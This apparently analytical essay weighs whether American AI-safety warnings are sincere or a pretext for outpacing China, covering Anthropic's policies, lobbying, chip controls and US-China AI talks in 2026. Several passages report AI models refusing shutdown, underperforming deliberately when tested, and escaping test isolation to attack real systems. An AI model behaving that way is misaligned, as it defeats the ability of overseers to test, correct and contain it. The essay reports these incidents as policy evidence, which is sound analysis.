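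Only days before, several companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed and that it published its own position three days later. In it, Amodei again warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's and called for a crackdown on distillation. Someone who wants both a slower pace and a weaker China would sign the other letter and refuse this one, but so would someone who wants to protect a company from cheap Chinese competition.

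### The evidence against the laboratories

The most damaging conduct was Anthropic's decision, when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, to drop its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge requires no sacrifice until the danger is near, so an insincere company would keep it for years and drop it just before having to act on it.

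A sincere company might also drop the pledge, for the reason Axios gives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of sincere firms and 80 per cent of insincere ones would abandon such a pledge. A reader who was 80 per cent confident of the company's sincerity would fall to 67 per cent, and one at 50 per cent would fall to 33. That is a bigger loss of trust than the call for a lead caused, so the dropped pledge is stronger evidence for critics who want to argue from conduct. Amodei has since written that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he did not say what would change his mind.

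Anthropic's lobbying for export controls is weaker evidence that its safety warnings are insincere than it looks. ChinaTalk records that when DeepSeek's success seemed to show the controls had failed, Amodei said it made them "even more existentially important". The company has also reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, for offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Both facts show how much Anthropic wants America to win. But the worked example already accounts for that wish, so a critic who lowers the figure again for every speech about chips is counting the same evidence several times.

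Some of this conduct costs Anthropic business. Chhabra told the Senate committee that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted countries. A company that only wanted money would have kept those customers. Giving them up suggests that Anthropic's fear of Chinese power is real, but it isn't evidence of whether the company also fears runaway AI.

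The repeal of Biden's order and Trump's refusal to slow down tell us nothing about Amodei's sincerity, because he argued against the government's position.

### China as an argument against regulation

American companies do have a record of using China to protect themselves. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018 after a data scandal at Facebook, a photographer captured his notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) reports that, if asked about breaking up the company, he planned to answer that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He also told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years later he told an antitrust hearing that China was exporting its own version of the internet, though Fortune (2020) pointed out that he had earlier spent years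 trying to bring Facebook into China. The argument did not protect him for long, and Fortune (2021) describes Congress's anger reaching new heights after the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. This was seven years before the Commission recommended an American project. Nobody has shown that the Chinese programme exists, and one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

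After that the argument was mostly about rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website carrying the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the US government's planned AI strategy, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. That August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund of over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

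Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic, so the publication has reasons to dislike this lobbying. Still, other researchers agree with much of its account. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the idea of a Chinese AGI to resist oversight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was almost entirely constructed and promoted by "US-associated actors". Zhu Songchun's 2023 appeal is an exception, but Beijing did not turn it into a crash programme.

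This history shows Americans presenting private interests as national ones, but it does not support the Chinese critics' charge that talk of safety serves the race. In these cases, Americans used talk of the race to defeat safety rules and other regulation. If SB 1047 had been part of a plan to hold China back, Andreessen Horowitz would hardly have fought it by warning that it would help China.

The history also weakens the critics' first premise. If Zuckerberg talked about China mainly to save his company, his words are poor evidence that he cared who won. Some American talk of a race may be as insincere as the critics believe the safety warnings are. Readers in Beijing who take every such speech as a statement of national purpose may overestimate how much the speakers want a race.

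A call to race justifies more suspicion of companies in general. OpenAI used China to argue for looser rules in 2025, and a year later its chief executive agreed that the industry should slow down. The Hugging Face attack may have changed his mind, or the company may say whatever suits it at the time. A reader who distrusts companies could reasonably start the worked example with a 20 per cent chance that the warnings are sincere. The call for a lead lowers that to 14 per cent, and a pause that insincere firms would make only 5 per cent of the time then raises it to 50 per cent. A pause can therefore persuade a sceptic if it requires enough sacrifice, though few so far have.

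### What the measures do, whatever the motive

None of this counts against the effect claim. That claim is plainly right about chip controls, whether their supporters fear a rogue AI, the Chinese army or a cheaper competitor.

The Chinese reading is partly right about the slowdown. As Kumari explains in *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Alberto says openly in a newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that pacing "need not compromise Western AI hegemony because China is too far behind". Under such a plan, China could come closer, but America would speed up again before China overtook it. A Chinese official can see that the plan is meant to keep America first without doubting anyone's honesty.

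The laws that Amodei proposed in November would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. An American company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. If it built two such models a year, it would go without its newest model's help for four to six months of that year. It could still use older models, so it would lose less time than that, but the rule would shrink the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months.

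So the effect depends on which of his proposals the government adopts. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips abroad. It would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences. Days later Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him rejecting any "robust" regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) gives the word as "globalist", which would leave more room for American laws.

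Washington tightened the controls that hold China back while refusing limits that might slow American companies. Business Standard links the new rule to a spying scandal around Nvidia that had strengthened the hawks in Congress. Fear of runaway AI does not seem to have been the reason, and the government could have done the same even if Amodei had never issued a warning.

His proposals can still help America stay ahead in a way he may not intend. In his plan, chip controls give America time, and slowing development lets it use that time for safety. If the government adopts only the controls, China falls further behind and nobody becomes more careful. According to Punto Informatico, a law on AI development has a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

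## Whether Beijing acts as if the warnings were a pretext

The Chinese government's decisions are better evidence of what Chinese leaders believe than editorials are, because a newspaper loses nothing by calling American warnings a pretext. The government has to decide what rules to impose on its own laboratories, whether to talk to Washington about AI, and how hard to try to catch up.

China's leaders may think Americans have invented the danger, or exaggerated it so much that China can ignore it. They may think the danger is real and Americans are exploiting it, which is what most of the Chinese critics think. Or they may have no firm opinion about American motives and let the accusation circulate because it is useful. It gives negotiators a grievance to raise in talks about chips, pleases nationalists at home, and gives developing countries a reason not to leave the rules to Washington.

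| | Danger invented | Danger real but exploited | Accusation mainly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at home | Little about loss of control | Real precautions, on Chinese terms | No clear prediction |
| Talks with Washington | None, or only for show | Yes, if China can refuse terms | Yes, with safety traded for chips |
| Official tone | Dismissive everywhere | Worried about AI, hostile to American remedies | Harsh where it costs nothing, mild before summits |
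| American race proposals | Race back with little caution | Catch up, with some caution | No clear prediction |

The last two explanations overlap, since a government that distrusts American remedies can also find it useful to say so.

### A safety framework on the day of the rejection

On 14 September 2026, the day the Foreign Ministry spoke of "fearmongering", China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI was showing signs of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help to make better AI systems. It called for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress went beyond what people could foresee and control. Two days earlier, Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down.

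The committee can't have written the document in reply to him. It runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes and companies among those who helped to draft it, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an earlier version from 2024 already said that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. That was two months before the Commission asked for its AGI programme. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". The American race proposals did not create this official worry or end it.

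One passage is very hard to reconcile with a belief that Americans invented the danger. Citing industry reports, the committee described models that refused to shut down, deliberately did badly when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee named no companies, but the last description fits the July attack on Hugging Face, for which OpenAI and outside evaluators had supplied much of the public evidence. The committee would be unlikely to have included such reports in a Chinese government-backed document if it thought American laboratories were making them up. It also warned that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack other systems and, in severe cases, cause widespread damage without warning.

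The same document treats American policy as a danger. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 accused "individual countries" of using export controls and technology monopolies to maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain. OhmyNews adds that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The Korean article concludes that Americans fear technology escaping people's control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. That contrast is too simple, because TC260 plainly fears both.

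A government can easily issue a document of this kind, and the committee still called innovation and development the "first priority". Rules that companies must obey are better evidence. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a May 2026 policy in which three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of agents. These rules will cost Chinese companies money, but they don't limit how fast laboratories may build stronger models. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies either. Its officials seem to regard AI as dangerous but governable, which would be a sincere reason to reject Amodei's slowdown.

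### The security minister's fear

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in a government outlet on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. He called for comprehensively strengthening AI security.

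Chen, whose job as a minister includes protecting China from foreign attack, thus took seriously what the American companies said about their models' ability to hack. Some Chinese scholars, by contrast, had suspected Anthropic of using frightening research results to impress investors.

However, Chen's article does not show that he fears runaway AI, because it was about what American models could do to China. Someone can believe both that Mythos is a dangerous weapon and that Amodei talks about human extinction to keep such weapons in American hands. Chen also had an institutional reason to stress a foreign threat, as his ministry did when it warned about AI in 2023.

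Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had warned about AI itself on 1 September, saying that frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems needed particular vigilance. China already had its own reason to worry. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

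### Talks before and after the race proposals

On 16 November 2024, three days before the Commission published its report, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and probably required neither side to give up much, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war without its approval. But it shows that Beijing would endorse an American concern about AI when the commitment bound both countries equally.

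Little followed for 18 months, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Commission's proposal may not have caused this gap, since Biden left office two months into it and a trade war followed, so the gap doesn't establish that race proposals destroy trust. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could want that even if neither trusted the other at all.

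Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, told the news agency AFP that keeping arguments over chips in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere, TAG24 reports. The governments instead held their first AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, as the Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). UDN reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. Both men also handle the trade talks, so either could easily have offered help on AI safety in return for concessions on chips or tariffs. There is no public record that either did, and because both governments accepted the arrangement, it doesn't prove that Beijing wanted such a deal.

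### One dialogue with two names

Xi's visit to Washington at the end of September produced a modest agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House described much the same outcome but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

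Trump had begun to call all AI "super intelligence", and he claimed that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using the term "artificial intelligence". The American wording therefore doesn't mean that Beijing agreed to discuss superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

The incident channel matters more than the name and is less settled. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the governments had defined an "incident", and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would also need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how bad an incident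 must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A government that thought runaway AI was a fiction would have little use for such a channel except as a friendly gesture before a trade deal, which the September announcement could have been. That explanation will become much less plausible if Beijing sets up a technical staff and makes Chinese companies report their accidents.

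### October and November

On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors, a co-chair of the Asia Society and a New York Times columnist, that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI together. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he wanted the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide. Given his visitors' positions, he could expect an American audience.

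The American side was less united. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

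On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and still asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

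If Beijing regarded safety talks only as something to trade for chips, this was a good moment to withdraw them, as it had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. But Xi was hosting a summit and wanted tariff cuts, and the AI talks were part of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over them could have endangered the cuts. His restraint is therefore weak evidence that he fears runaway AI, but somewhat better evidence that China will discuss safety without Washington first relaxing its chip controls.

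After the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times reported Xi's remarks as being about human control of AI in general. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as major military ones. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". Chinese officials could read these remarks as showing that Trump wants both safety and victory.

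UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Officials were still settling its agenda and participants that month. It is unclear whether the round went ahead or what it produced. Trump and Xi were to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the trade truce unfinished.

### An audience in the developing world

China has meanwhile promoted its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. The September framework calls WAICO an "authoritative, open platform" and expresses hope that it will help bring about global rules. The Foreign Ministry also says the United Nations should play the main role, but has not made clear how the two would divide the work.

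In a June article, People's Daily Online (2026) explained the appeal of the Chinese approach and listed practical help for poorer countries, including a translation system for earthquake relief in Myanmar and weather warnings for Djibouti and Mongolia. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, presented China's approach as a third choice alongside strict European regulation and American self-regulation. People's Daily Online also accused Americans of reviving the "China threat" to protect their dominance.

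The accusation is useful here whether or not the people making it believe it. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia has more reason to join the Chinese-led WAICO if it sees American rules as a way to keep everyone else behind than if it expects fair treatment under them. China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club whose rules come before its guest list, but countries that did not help design WAICO could make the same complaint about China.

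The theory that Beijing merely tells different audiences what they want to hear does not fit all of this material, because some texts gave the same readers both criticism of Americans and a call to cooperate with them. In the June article, Li Yan, whose institute has ties to the Ministry of State Security, accused Americans of manufacturing a Chinese threat. He also said that AI creates new security risks for all countries and that China and the United States should deal with them together. The China Daily editorial that called Amodei's appeal "self-serving" also said the two countries should "cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", as The Straits Times quotes it.

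Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also sounded different on consecutive days. On 14 September he criticised fearmongering, and on 15 September he urged countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But he was answering different questions. Reuters had asked on the first day about the danger of a Chinese lead, and journalists asked on the second about the danger of AI. He could have meant both answers, even if the change could look like a retreat before the summit.

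### Refusing the slowdown and wanting the chips

Beijing's refusal to slow down is the best evidence that it treats the warnings as a pretext. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He called AI a core part of national sovereignty, which Beijing would not risk after years of closing the gap.

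However, even a government that fully shared Amodei's fears might refuse his terms. He wanted China to cooperate on the pace of AI while export controls widened the American lead. Washington has not officially offered a joint slowdown either, because Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei proposed it. So nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an American government offer that bound both countries equally. An offer like the one Salib proposes would test this much better than a company's essay did.

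China's demands for relief from technology restrictions are also hard to interpret. Chinese officials object whenever Washington tightens its controls, and the framework lists such controls as a safety risk. Yet AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. He thought China was trying to build its own chips instead. If he is right, Beijing wants to end its dependence on America more than it wants the H200. But he had reasons to make the American controls sound successful, and Chinese buyers may just want a better chip.

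The missing orders also bear on whether China responded to the American proposals with a crash programme of its own. A state rushing to build AGI would probably buy every good chip it could get, while one preparing for a long contest might accept a delay to build up its own suppliers. No Chinese programme set up in response to the Commission's proposal has come to light. China's latest Five-Year Plan stresses the use of AI across the economy, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. This fits Lu Chuanying's account of China's path to AGI, but China also funds AGI research, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan.

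### What outsiders cannot see

The party publishes short, edited accounts of its leaders' meetings, and these leave out disagreements. It is not publicly known whether any senior leader has read the Commission's recommendation or Amodei's essay, or what Chinese intelligence agencies have told the leadership about American plans. It is also not known whether anyone corrected Li and Yang's confusion of Stargate with the Commission's proposal before it reached a decision-maker.

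Chinese agencies may not agree with one another, either. The internet regulator writes about agents that escape, the security minister about American models that attack China, and the Commerce Ministry about fabricated grounds for sanctions. Each describes the danger it would have to deal with. Asking what "Beijing" believes risks the same error that some Chinese critics make when they treat "Washington" as one person.

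China's use of the incident channel could eventually provide better evidence than official statements. Suppose a Chinese model escapes from a laboratory and the Americans have not yet noticed. Chinese leaders who think talk of AI risk is mainly a weapon against them will expect Washington to use the news to justify more sanctions, and will probably keep quiet. A prompt warning to Washington would show that they feared the runaway model more than the sanctions.
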